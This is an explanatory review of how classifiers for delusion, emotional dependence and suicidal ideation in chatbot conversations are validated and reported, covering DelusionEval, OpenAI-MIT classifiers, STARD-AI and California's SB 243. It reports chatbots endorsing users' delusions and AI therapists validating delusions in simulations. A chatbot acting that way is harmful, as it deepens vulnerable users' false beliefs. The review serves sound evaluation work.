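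Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the classifier and the reviewers give a role-play the same wrong label, the test counts that mistake as a success. Moore and colleagues refined their instructions over three rounds by examining disagreements between the model and the human raters. This is a sensible way to write clear instructions, but it also teaches the model the raters' habits, including any mistaken ones.

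Label errors can also affect research that builds on the labels. Mehta and colleagues used the labels to estimate how delusional messages from the user and the chatbot influence later ones, and found that the chatbot's influence on the user lasted longer than the user's influence on the chatbot. But the labeling model read the three preceding messages as context. If seeing a delusional message made the model more likely to label the next one delusional, some of the apparent influence would come from the labeling.

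### Other classifiers and judges from 2026

In 2026, researchers published several other tools for detecting delusions or grading replies to them. The tests of these tools are informative, but they don't measure false alarms among ordinary chatbot users.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) introduces DelusionScore, a classifier trained on 3,000 Reddit posts. Half came from forums associated with delusions and half from other forums, and each post was labeled according to its forum. On posts held back for testing, the classifier had a precision of 94%, a recall of 88% and a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 93%. Yet when two people labeled 100 of the posts, their labels matched the forum labels only 80% of the time. The classifier may have done better than they did because it learned what each forum tends to discuss, which is easier than recognizing a delusion. The researchers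 then used the classifier to score simulated chatbot conversations, where those patterns may not help.

Reese and colleagues tested LLM judges on 64 replies to 16 messages adapted from clinical case descriptions. The best judge had a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus, close to the 0.80 between the two human raters. Because all 16 messages came from a person with delusions or hallucinations, the test shows that a judge can grade replies to people with psychosis, but not whether it can distinguish their messages from fiction such as a short story.

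*Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) compared several language models with expert annotators. The models were better at detecting delusions than at naming their type. Spoken diaries may be closer to natural speech than case descriptions, but they don't include a chatbot that encourages the delusion.

### DelusionEval

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses the harmed users' chats to test newer chatbots. It takes 589 conversation excerpts of up to 20 messages each from 18 people and has newer models reply to each user message. An LLM judge then checks the replies for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

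The researchers had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any model would look better by comparison. They measured this effect by rerunning GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. The rate of delusional behavior fell from 86% in the original chats to 50% in the rerun, though some of the drop may be because the rerun lacked system prompts or memories of earlier chats. GPT-5.4's rate was 16%, which is more fairly compared with the 50% than with the 86%.

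Errors by the judge make even that comparison uncertain. The paper cites the 77.9% accuracy from the earlier study, but that figure is for Gemini 3 Flash, and the new judge was GPT-5.1. If GPT-5.1 performed as Gemini did on random messages, with a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 11.8%, the Rogan–Gladen correction would change GPT-4o's rate from 50% to about 60%, and GPT-5.4's from 16% to about 6%. The newer model's true improvement could therefore be much larger than the published scores indicate.

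DelusionEval is more realistic than a test on invented messages, and it shows the effect of long conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the context, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. But the test has no harmless chats, so it can't penalize a chatbot for treating a novelist as deluded. A low rate of bad behavior also doesn't guarantee a helpful reply. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had one of the lowest rates of delusional behavior, at about 13%, but it discouraged harm in only 5% of the replies checked for this, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

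## Emotional dependence: from flagged messages to a judgement about a person

Emotional dependence is a pattern in how someone uses a chatbot over weeks or months and in what they give up for it. A single message rarely shows this, although it can sometimes show that a user holds a delusional belief. Because a classifier works from messages, identifying dependent users requires combining many labels into one judgement about each person. Combining them can introduce further errors, even if most of the labels are right.

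The best-known classifiers for this purpose come from a project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Steven Adler used classifiers from the same project on Allan Brooks's chats.

### Twenty-five classifiers in two tiers

EmoClassifiersV1 is a set of 25 prompts, each of which has a language model answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to one question about a conversation. The top tier consists of five broad classifiers for loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and potential dependence. Potential dependence here means hints that the user depends on the chatbot for emotional validation or support.

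The other 20 classifiers test for more specific signs. Twelve apply to the user's messages, including one that tests whether the user would rather discuss their feelings with the chatbot than with people. Six apply to the chatbot's messages, including one for its use of pet names, and two apply to exchanges between the user and the chatbot. A specific classifier runs only if at least one of the broad classifiers linked to it has returned "yes". This saves a lot of computing, because most ChatGPT conversations have little emotional content.

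Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against "a small set of internal conversation examples" and report no sensitivity or specificity. They expect some mistakes and present the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of conversation, not as precise readings of individual chats. This use is reasonable if errors are about equally common in the groups they compare.

The classifiers were applied in two studies. One covered more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, which no person read. It compared "power users" of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time speech feature, with a random control group of people who used the same mode. Power users were those who, on at least one day, were among the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in that mode.

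*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other study, a randomized trial, in full. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice versions, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Of the 2,539 recruits, 981 completed the trial.

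### What one message can show

Some of the prompts are broad. The one for affectionate language also covers appreciation, and gives "Thank you for being here" as an example. The one for distress when the chatbot is unavailable includes frustration when it fails to serve the user's purpose, so a programmer annoyed by broken code might trigger it.

Sharma and colleagues used much stricter instructions in their study of Claude.ai. They instructed their attachment classifier not to count gratitude, personal disclosure or a single moment of feeling understood. The same thank-you message could therefore be positive in one study and negative in the other without either classifier classifying it incorrectly.

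*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional overreliance more strictly, as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or harmful to a person's autonomy. A reviewer still needs earlier messages to see whether reliance is increasing, and needs to know about the user's other relationships to see whether it is exclusive. For example, someone who tells a chatbot "I always feel better after talking to you" may say the same to a friend.

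Even with a full history, the result depends on the unit of analysis. Suppose two users each send 190 messages across ten chats, and a classifier flags ten messages from each.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the flagged messages are | All in one chat | One in each chat |
| Share of messages flagged | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Share of chats with a flag | 10% | 100% |
| User flagged if any chat is | Yes | Yes |

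User B looks ten times as dependent as user A if researchers count flagged chats, but equally dependent if they count flagged messages. User A may have had one terrible evening, while user B may say something warm at the end of every chat. In the trial, Phang and colleagues report the share of conversations with a flag, while Fang and colleagues report the share of flagged messages.

### False alarms grow with the length of a chat

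In the trial data, Phang and colleagues ran the specific classifiers on each message or exchange and counted the whole conversation as positive if any of them was flagged. Each additional message is another chance for a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags a share e of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n messages is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, this gives:

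| Harmless messages in the conversation | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they could have more flagged conversations than light users even if nobody in either group showed any sign of dependence.

Errors within one conversation are unlikely to be independent. If a user jokingly calls the chatbot "my love" throughout a chat, the classifier may make the same mistake 50 times. For a given error rate per message, this clustering means fewer conversations contain a false alarm. But the classifier would flag the same few users repeatedly, which could look like persistent dependence.

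The researchers recognized this problem and tested an adjustment. They chose a standard length of K messages and calculated how often a random sample of K messages from the conversation would include at least one flagged message. For a conversation with N messages, of which m are flagged, the adjusted score is:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. Conversations with fewer than K messages keep their original score of 0 or 1. If K is 10, a 200-message conversation with one flagged message scores 0.05 instead of 1, and one with 20 flagged messages scores 0.66. In the example with a 0.1% error rate, the average score of a harmless 200-message conversation falls from 18% to 1%, the same as for a ten-message conversation.

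The adjustment removes the effect of length but doesn't distinguish false alarms from true ones. A long chat also scores 0.05 if its only flagged message is a sincere statement that the user can't cope without the chatbot. With the adjustment, Phang and colleagues found a similar overall pattern, though the heaviest users scored relatively lower. They report unadjusted scores in their main results because these are easier to interpret.

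The model classified each of the 3 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations as a whole, so the calculation doesn't apply directly. Length could still affect the results. A long conversation contains more text that the model could mistake for signs of dependence, but it can also make a brief sign easier to miss.

The same problem arises when researchers combine conversations into a label for a user. If 1% of harmless conversations are wrongly flagged, a rule that flags anyone with at least one positive conversation would wrongly flag 18% of people with 20 harmless conversations and 63% of people with 100. Phang and colleagues avoid this by using the share of each user's conversations that are flagged. That share is unreliable for people with few conversations, since one false alarm in three conversations gives 33%.

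An "any conversation" rule can greatly raise the share of users counted, even when the labels are right. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that 11.8% of 1,131 Character.AI users surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Among the 237 who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a model classified as companionship. The donors may differ from other users, and a person can want companionship without it being their main reason. But the donors also gave about 20 sessions each on average. If everyone had 20 sessions, each with an independent one-in-eight chance of involving companionship, about 93% of users would have at least one such session.

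### What the first tier misses

The two-tier structure causes the opposite error because, as in two-stage crisis detection, the second tier can't recover what the first one misses. The researchers record a "no" for any specific classifier that never ran. If the first tier passes on 70% of the conversations in which a user prefers the chatbot to people, sensitivity to that preference can't exceed 70%.

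These misses may be concentrated in one type of user. In the trial, Fang and colleagues linked high emotional dependence and problematic use with heavy use for practical purposes, such as advice, explanations and brainstorming. These conversations tended to have little emotional content, so a first tier designed to find emotional conversations could miss some people with the highest dependence scores. But Fang and colleagues linked each of these features to dependence separately, so they did not show that the same people had all of them.

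OpenAI also built a second version, EmoClassifiersV2, which has 53 classifiers, each with its own internal validation set, and no first-tier filter. Having more classifiers and no filter made it more expensive to run, and the researchers used it only on the trial data. They could estimate what the first version misses by running that version's specific classifiers on a random sample of conversations that its first tier rejected.

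### How far the classifiers matched what people reported

On average, power users triggered every classifier more often than the control group did, and they triggered some classifiers more than twice as often. But most of the roughly 6,000 power users whose chats were mainly in English rarely or never triggered most classifiers. A small number of these users triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. Emotional use of ChatGPT was therefore concentrated among a small share of users, even within this unusually active group.

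The researchers also received 4,076 survey replies, 1,743 from power users and 2,333 from controls. The two groups' answers differed only slightly. Power users were a little more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say they would be upset if its voice or personality changed, but most people in both groups didn't see it as a friend. Because people chose whether to answer, the replies may not represent either group.

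Phang and colleagues had both survey answers and classifier results for about 400 users. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations flagged for affection, seeking support and attributing human qualities to the chatbot. This is evidence that the classifiers detect something users would recognize. But regarding a chatbot as a friend isn't the same as depending on it, and a difference in averages doesn't show how many individuals a classifier would label correctly.

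The trial allowed a closer comparison because participants completed a questionnaire on emotional dependence. Those who used ChatGPT most reported more dependence by the end and triggered the classifiers more often. Participants who were lonelier at the start also triggered them more often, but Phang and colleagues did not see a similar pattern for initial scores on the emotional dependence or problematic use questionnaires, the two closest to the target condition.

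The trial had too few dependent people for a strong test, so this result doesn't prove that the classifiers can't detect dependence. When participants first completed the questionnaire, after the first week, their average score was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.73. With so few high scores, even a good classifier might show little association with them.

The type of conversation is another reason for caution. Participants assigned to personal topics triggered the classifiers more often, which the researchers expected because the prompts included reflecting on a treasured memory. Yet after accounting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that this group reported less emotional dependence than people who chose their own topics, so ranking the two groups' dependence by flagged conversations would have put them in the wrong order.

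Flagged conversations and dependence are both linked to heavy use, but this is weak evidence that they are linked to each other. Suppose usage has a correlation of 0.3 with flagged conversations and 0.3 with dependence. The correlation between flags and dependence could then be anywhere from −0.82 to 1. If usage were the only connection between them, the correlation would be 0.09, and flags would explain less than 1% of the variation in dependence.

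### From a group difference to one person

Suppose a classifier flags twice as many heavy users as controls, and dependence is more common among heavy users. The classifier could still be useless for finding dependent individuals if it detects only habits that come with heavy use.

| | Heavy users | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dependent | 200 (2%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Flagged | 2,000 | 1,000 |
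| Flagged and dependent | 40 (2% of those flagged) | 5 (0.5% of those flagged) |

Within each group, flagged users are no more likely to be dependent than unflagged users. The company would learn just as much by looking at how often people use the product. To show that the classifier adds information beyond usage, researchers would have to compare flagged and unflagged users with similar usage.

In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations from OpenAI's own data, most classifiers triggered three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats. This difference probably came from who used each mode. When the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. They suggest that people who want such conversations are more likely to choose voice.

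Heavy use is also a poor proxy for dependence. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours may be lonely, but they may also be practising Spanish or speaking because they can't type. Zhang and colleagues found that more intensive chatbot use was associated with higher well-being overall, whereas using a chatbot for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially when use was intensive.

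Following the same people over time comes closer to a judgement about a person. Phang and colleagues calculated whether the share of flagged conversations rose or fell for each power user with at least 14 days of activity. For most users it stayed flat or fell, and for a small group it rose. But users entered the study on an exceptionally busy day, so some of the decline may be regression to the mean. A rise could also reflect a bereavement or a breakup, which the researchers had no information about.

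### Questionnaires, interviews and later outcomes

Testing a classifier on individuals requires a reference standard for dependence. A questionnaire is the cheapest option and can cover things people never type to a chatbot. The trial used the Affective Dependence Scale, which is based on a concept that includes longing for a partner, loss of autonomy and self-deception. People who are deceiving themselves may not report it accurately. Calculating sensitivity and specificity also requires dividing participants into dependent and non-dependent, but the trial analyzed average scores without making that division.

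*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) compared existing dependence questionnaires with young adults' own views of their dependence. Of 290 people aged 18 to 25, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots. Yet on average this group disagreed with the questionnaires' statements, including items from the two scales used in the OpenAI–MIT trial. The median answer to a statement about being emotionally dependent was the lowest possible, both for this group and for everyone else.

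Most of these participants meant something other than emotional dependence, so the questionnaires may not be wrong about it. They described using AI for schoolwork, decisions and everyday tasks, and only five of the 74 used it for companionship. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) points out that most current questionnaires combine different kinds of reliance into a single severity score, and it validates a scale designed to separate them, the LLM-D12. A classifier for emotional dependence could look inaccurate against a combined score simply because many high scorers rely on the chatbot for homework.

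In a clinical interview, a psychologist could ask about sleep, relationships and failed attempts to cut down, and follow up on vague answers. This would probably be the best way to judge a person's current state, but it is expensive and needs agreed criteria. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) says that the LLM-D12 measures dependency but doesn't diagnose addiction, and that clinical tools for addiction also require relapse and loss of control. Neither of the OpenAI–MIT studies used clinical interviews as a reference standard.

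Following users over time can show whether a pattern of use comes before harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted less human interaction and, through it, lower well-being. It identified companionship from users' own accounts of their purposes and chatbot relationships, so it did not test a classifier that reads chats. Well-being can also fall because of illness or unemployment. And if a company helps the users its classifier flags, some may never come to harm, which would make correct flags look like false alarms.

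These standards measure different things, and mixing them can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines emotional dependence as including intense craving, unhealthy submission and self-deception. It cites OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment to ChatGPT as evidence that some users have become dependent or are at risk. That estimate comes only from messages and doesn't show how many users meet the report's definition.

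### Detectors for companion apps

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published detectors for 14 overreliance behaviors, such as treating the chatbot as a real companion, deferring to its judgement and wanting no one else. They tested the detectors on 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Three to five people labeled each history, and the majority view was the reference standard.

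At least one of the behaviors appeared in 63% of the histories, but only 9.8% of users' messages contained any. Five histories contained 61% of those messages, so the results depend heavily on a few people. The most common behavior was sharing details of one's private life, which alone would not count as attachment under Sharma and colleagues' instructions. Observable harm linked to the chatbot appeared in only 12 histories.

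For 12 of the 14 behaviors, at least one combination of model and prompt reached 0.70 on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best combination using the same data on which they report its score. The detector for feeling less alone scored perfectly, but on only seven messages from four histories. Even if those seven were independent, it could still miss up to 35% of such messages.

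Nguyen and colleagues used four negative examples for every positive one and warn that precision would differ at the natural rate. Claims that the chatbot was uniquely able to meet the user's needs made up 16 of 12,726 user messages, or 0.13%. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 96% in their test but about 10% if only 0.13% of messages were positive. Half of the negative examples were deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rate on ordinary messages might be lower. But the researchers had also removed 41 histories that consisted entirely of role-play, a likely source of false alarms on Character.AI.

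No detector found compulsive return to the chatbot, and the human reviewers found only one example. Nguyen and colleagues explain that identifying this behavior requires evidence from several sessions. A record of when someone opens the app could be better evidence than the words of any message, though a person who opens it 40 times a day may be using it for work.

The donors came from an earlier study that had surveyed users about their attachment to chatbots, but Nguyen and colleagues tested the detectors only against human labels. To test whether the detectors identify dependent people, a study would compare each user's results over several months with an interview and a later follow-up. It would need many users, because dependence is rare. Phang and colleagues had both survey answers and classifier results for 400 people. If 1% of users were dependent, that group would include only about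 four cases.

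## Reporting standards: applying STARD-AI to conversation classifiers

Several figures in earlier sections are hard to judge because basic information is missing. OpenAI gave prevalence estimates without the error rates of the system behind them, and Phang and colleagues gave no sensitivity or specificity for their 25 classifiers. Studies of diagnostic tests in medical journals had the same problem, so researchers created STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy), a checklist of what every accuracy study should disclose. STARD-AI, a version for AI tests, appeared in September 2025. It was designed for medical diagnosis, but most of it applies to conversation classifiers with small changes.

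### What the checklists require

The 2015 version of STARD has 30 items, listed in the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist*. They cover how the researchers found participants, how they applied the test and the reference standard, and whether the assessors of each could see the other's results. Researchers also have to cross-tabulate the two sets of results and give confidence intervals.

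Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) extended the STARD checklist to 40 items, some with several parts, in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. They report that more than 240 people took part in the consensus process. *AUDIT-AI*, a copy of the checklist adapted for a study of software that detects AI-written text, marks 14 requirements as new and four as revised.

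STARD-AI's new requirements cover the source of the data, the labelers' experience, how the developers trained and tested the model, and any commercial interests. Researchers should also report whether they store the model's outputs so that others can audit them. The addition most relevant to spectrum bias is item 28, on whether the test data match the distribution of the target condition in the population where the test will be used. A developer who tested on equal numbers of crises and routine messages would have to report that the mix in live use is very different.

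### Good reporting and good design

A study can disclose everything STARD-AI requires and still be badly biased. Item 10, for example, requires a study to report whether its participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series, so a study that reports a convenience series meets the requirement. Reviewers of medical tests use a separate tool, QUADAS, to judge whether that choice distorted the results.

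*QUADAS-2* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2011) sets out four areas to judge: patient selection, the index test (the test under study), the reference standard, and flow and timing. A successor, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. The University of Bristol publishes QUADAS-3 online and lists the tool's four areas as participants, index test, target condition and analysis.

Under *QUADAS-3* (Rutjes, 2026), reviewers now judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one verdict on a whole study. This suits classifier papers well. For example, the Verily filter's specificity on artificial messages deserves a different verdict from its specificity on NVIDIA's. Reviewers first describe an ideal accuracy trial for their question, then compare the real study with it. For a crisis classifier on a general assistant, the ideal might be a large random sample of live conversations, all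 read by clinicians who cannot see the classifier's flags.

TRIPOD guidelines cover models that estimate a person's diagnosis or prognosis. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* applies to studies that develop or evaluate a language model for use in healthcare. It would suit a paper on how a telehealth company built and prompted its crisis classifier, or one on the quality of a therapy chatbot's replies. It suits a general-purpose chatbot less well, because that isn't a healthcare setting. STARD-AI is the better guide for the narrower question of how often a classifier's flags match clinicians' judgement. A paper that covers both building and testing a classifier could reasonably use both guidelines.

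### From patients to conversations

The table lists the items that matter most for conversation classifiers, numbered as in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

| STARD-AI requirement | What a classifier's developer would report |
|---|---|
| Intended use and place in the workflow (3, 34) | What a flag sets off: a banner, human review or an alert to a relative |
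| Eligibility of participants and of data (7) | Which users, languages and conversations the test includes, and the unit of analysis |
| Where, when and how the researchers sampled (8–11) | The service and dates, and whether the chats are a random sample, a selection or invented |
| Severity among cases (26a) | How many cases are explicit, ambiguous or immediately dangerous |
| Alternative diagnoses among non-cases (26b) | How many non-cases are fiction, grief, jokes, past ideation or worry about a friend |
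| Flow of participants and missing data (20, 24) | How many flagged and unflagged chats reviewers read, and how the developer chose them |
| Blinding (17a, 17b) | Whether reviewers could see the classifier's output |
| Threshold, and whether it was fixed in advance (15c) | The threshold and the date the developer chose it |
| Cross-tabulation and confidence intervals (30, 31) | All four counts of the two-by-two table, with intervals |
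| Software version and enough detail to replicate (13, 15a) | The dated model version, the prompt and how much of the conversation the model reads |

Item 26b carries over especially well. An appendicitis study that followed it would report what was wrong with the patients who had stomach pain but no appendicitis, and a crisis classifier study would report how many non-cases look like crises. A reader of the Verily study would then know at once that its 900 non-crises were routine health messages.

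The Ash audit reports the flow of participants well, because its counts let readers see which sessions nobody read. Moore and colleagues gave separate results for flagged and random messages, which is useful although no STARD-AI item explicitly requires it.

Fixing the threshold in advance prevents a developer from choosing one that scored well by chance. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 crisis messages, and each prompt truly catches 90% of crises. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score around 95%, and the team will be tempted to publish that figure.

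A chatbot company should report its unit of analysis and its classifier's precision at stated prevalences, but STARD-AI has no separate item for either. It assumes that the unit is usually a patient, whereas a classifier's developer has to choose between messages, conversations and users. It also doesn't require precision at stated prevalences. Readers can learn from item 28 that prevalence in the test differs from prevalence in live use, but they would still have to calculate the precision in live use themselves.

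### The validation on 40 posts

An error in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) shows why the counts matter. In the study, AI systems treated simulated patients for alcohol use disorder in 369 therapy sessions. A language model classified each patient's messages as one of three kinds of crisis or as "no crisis". One kind was severe psychological decompensation, which includes acute psychosis.

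To check this detector, the researchers ran it on 40 Reddit posts, ten for each class.

| Class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent harm to others | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imminent harm to self | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Severe psychological decompensation | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| No crisis | 0.77 | 1.00 |

In the last row, a recall of 1.00 for "no crisis" means that the detector recognized all ten harmless posts, so it raised no false alarms. A precision of 0.77 means that 10 of the 13 posts it labeled "no crisis" were harmless. The other three were crises that it missed. Steenstra and colleagues interpret the row the opposite way, as a slight tendency to flag harmless posts as crises, which they consider a desirable bias in a safety system.

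The rest of the table confirms this. The detector found only seven of the ten decompensation posts, and it can't have put the other three in the two "imminent harm" classes, because both had perfect precision. The paper's overall accuracy of 93% also fits, since 37 correct out of 40 is 92.5%. Precision and recall can't have been swapped in the last row either, because recall on ten harmless posts must be a multiple of 0.1, and 0.77 is not.

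| | Labeled as a crisis | Labeled "no crisis" |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis posts | 27 | 3 |
| Harmless posts | 0 | 10 |

The detector's sensitivity to crises was therefore 27/30, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 73% to 98%. Its specificity was 100%, but a perfect score on only ten non-crisis posts is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 26%. The 0.77 is the negative predictive value under another name, and is this low only because three-quarters of the posts were crises.

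The misreading affects what the simulations can show. A second model assessed how the AI therapist handled a crisis only after the detector had found one. If the detector missed a psychotic episode, the therapist's failure to respond would not have been counted. The detector did worst on psychosis, and one of the paper's main findings is that the AI therapist validated delusions.

Even the perfect scores need careful reading, because the researchers selected the posts about harm to others using words such as "kill" and "stab", so the detector was tested only on explicit statements in that class. They describe the validation as preliminary, and a test of 40 posts can't be much more than that. But reporting the four counts would have immediately shown readers that the detector missed three crises.

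### A model report

The following report is for a hypothetical classifier in a companion app. It is short enough for a company to publish with each major version.

| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Use | Shows a helpline banner; not for alerting relatives or emergency services |
| Target condition | The user's own current suicidal thoughts, plans or intent; excludes fiction and worry about others |
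| Version | Model of August 3, 2026, prompt 14; reads the whole conversation |
| Threshold | A score of 0.30, fixed on August 20 using earlier data |
| Population | One random conversation from each of 400,000 adult users writing in English, September 1–14, 2026 |
| Conversations read | A random 1,000 of the 4,000 flagged and a random 6,000 of the 396,000 unflagged |
| Reviewers | Two clinicians, who read a shuffled mix without seeing scores or flags; kappa of 0.74; a third settled disagreements |
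| Severity | Of 606 cases found, 71 involved a plan or intent; all six missed cases involved thoughts only |
| False alarms | Of 400 found, 180 were fiction, 90 jokes or lyrics, 70 past ideation and 60 worry about someone else |
| Funding | The company employs the reviewers |

The counts come next, with estimates for all 400,000 conversations.

| | Cases found by reviewers | Non-cases found by reviewers | Estimated cases | Estimated non-cases |
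|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 400 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 5,994 | 396 | 395,604 |

The accuracy figures are calculated from these counts. The interval for sensitivity accounts only for uncertainty in the number of missed cases, which is by far the largest source of error.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86% | 74%–94% |
| Specificity | 99.60% | 99.57%–99.63% |
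| Precision at this app's prevalence of 0.7% | 60% | 57%–63% |
| Projected precision at a prevalence of 0.2% | 30% | – |
| Projected precision at a prevalence of 0.05% | 10% | – |

The projections assume that the error rates stay the same on another service, which a careful report would say beside the numbers.

The raw counts show that reviewers read a quarter of the flagged conversations but only one in 66 of the others, so readers can repeat the Begg–Greenes correction behind the 86%. The counts also show that the estimate of missed cases depends on only six conversations.

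The entry on use matters as much as the numbers. A precision of 60% is far higher than necessary for showing a helpline banner. If the company later wanted to alert relatives, it should count as true positives only the cases that would justify an alert. Of the 1,000 flagged conversations, 71 involved a plan or intent, so the precision for that purpose is about 7%.

### Objections and possible replies

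Chatbot companies change their models often, and a report on the August version may be wrong by October. Each report should therefore be dated, and the company should repeat the audit after any change to the model, prompt or threshold. Testing the new version on cases that reviewers have already found would save money, but it would favor the old version. Reviewers found 600 of the 606 cases through the old version's flags, so the old version scores 99% on them. An equally good new version with independent errors would score about 86%. For a fair comparison, the company should run both versions on the same new conversations and have clinicians read a random sample of each combination of verdicts.

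A classifier can also get worse without anyone changing it, because users pick up new slang for suicide, sometimes to get around filters. Regular random samples of unflagged chats can detect this, but slowly. If the invented classifier's sensitivity fell from 86% to 70%, the next sample of 6,000 unflagged conversations would contain about 13 missed cases instead of six, a difference that chance alone could produce or hide. Four quarterly samples together would contain about 51 instead of 24, which is much clearer, but the decline would be a year old by then.

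The work is also expensive, since one audit takes about 470 hours if two clinicians each spend two minutes on every conversation. A small company might have to read fewer conversations and publish wider intervals. That is still better than publishing no figures, because readers can see from a wide interval how uncertain the company's estimate is.

Privacy is a stronger objection to the audit than to the report, because the report contains only totals, but clinicians have to read thousands of harmless chats to produce them. STARD-AI doesn't require anyone to publish private chats, since item 40a covers restrictions on sharing data as well as its availability, but it offers no solution to the intrusion of clinicians reading them. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists how to protect privacy while reporting evaluations among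 the questions on which the industry has no agreed answer.

Published details could help people evade detection. A teenager who doesn't want a parent to receive an alert could learn from a published prompt which phrases to avoid. This is a good reason to withhold prompts and word lists, even though item 15a calls for enough detail to replicate the test. It doesn't apply to the counts, which reveal nothing about how to phrase a message. Publishing the threshold is riskier than publishing the counts but less risky than publishing the prompts. A threshold of 0.30 means little to a user who can't see scores, but someone with access to the classifier could test which wordings score below it.

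A company could give the full prompt, the threshold and the stored outputs to an outside auditor, who would confirm that the company fixed the threshold before the test and that the published counts are right. Saltz and Leibowicz note that legal sensitivity and competition limit what AI labs share with each other, and confidential audits would avoid some of those limits. According to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), the state's governor signed two bills in September 2026 that set standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems. Standards for auditors would help only if the auditor may also choose the sample, because an auditor who only checked the arithmetic on 344 conversations picked by the company's own models would miss any bias in the selection.

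### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, became law in October 2025. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and must publish details of the protocol on their websites.

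From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the operator's protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts and preventing harmful replies. The law limits the report to this information, so operators cannot include sensitivity, precision or the number of missed cases, though they may publish these figures elsewhere.

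SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. A company might argue that a high score on a curated test set is enough evidence.

An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have required regular independent audits and a count of how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Amendments in September 2025 replaced the audits with self-reporting. A later analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), quotes a letter in which the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support, partly for this reason. The audits would have checked compliance with the law, so they might not have measured accuracy either.

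Counts of referrals cannot reveal missed cases. The three invented operators below would all report the same number.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times a user expressed suicidal thoughts | 5,000 | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct referrals | 4,500 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Mistaken referrals | 5,500 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Referrals reported | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed | 500 | 21,000 | 1,000 |
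| Sensitivity | 90% | 30% | 50% |

Year-to-year changes are just as ambiguous, since a fall in referrals could mean fewer users in distress, fewer false alarms, more missed cases or a longer gap between banners.

An extremely low referral count could still reveal a gross failure. Suppose an app has a million weekly users, and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. That makes 78,000 occasions a year when a user should see a referral. If the operator reported only 2,000 referrals, it would have missed at least 97% of those occasions. But SB 243 does not require operators to report how many users they have, so the state would need to get that number elsewhere.

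The reports would be far more useful if they gave the total number of conversations and flags, how many of each the reviewers read at random, and how many cases they found in each sample. Anyone could then estimate sensitivity and precision as in the model report, and none of the numbers would identify a user.

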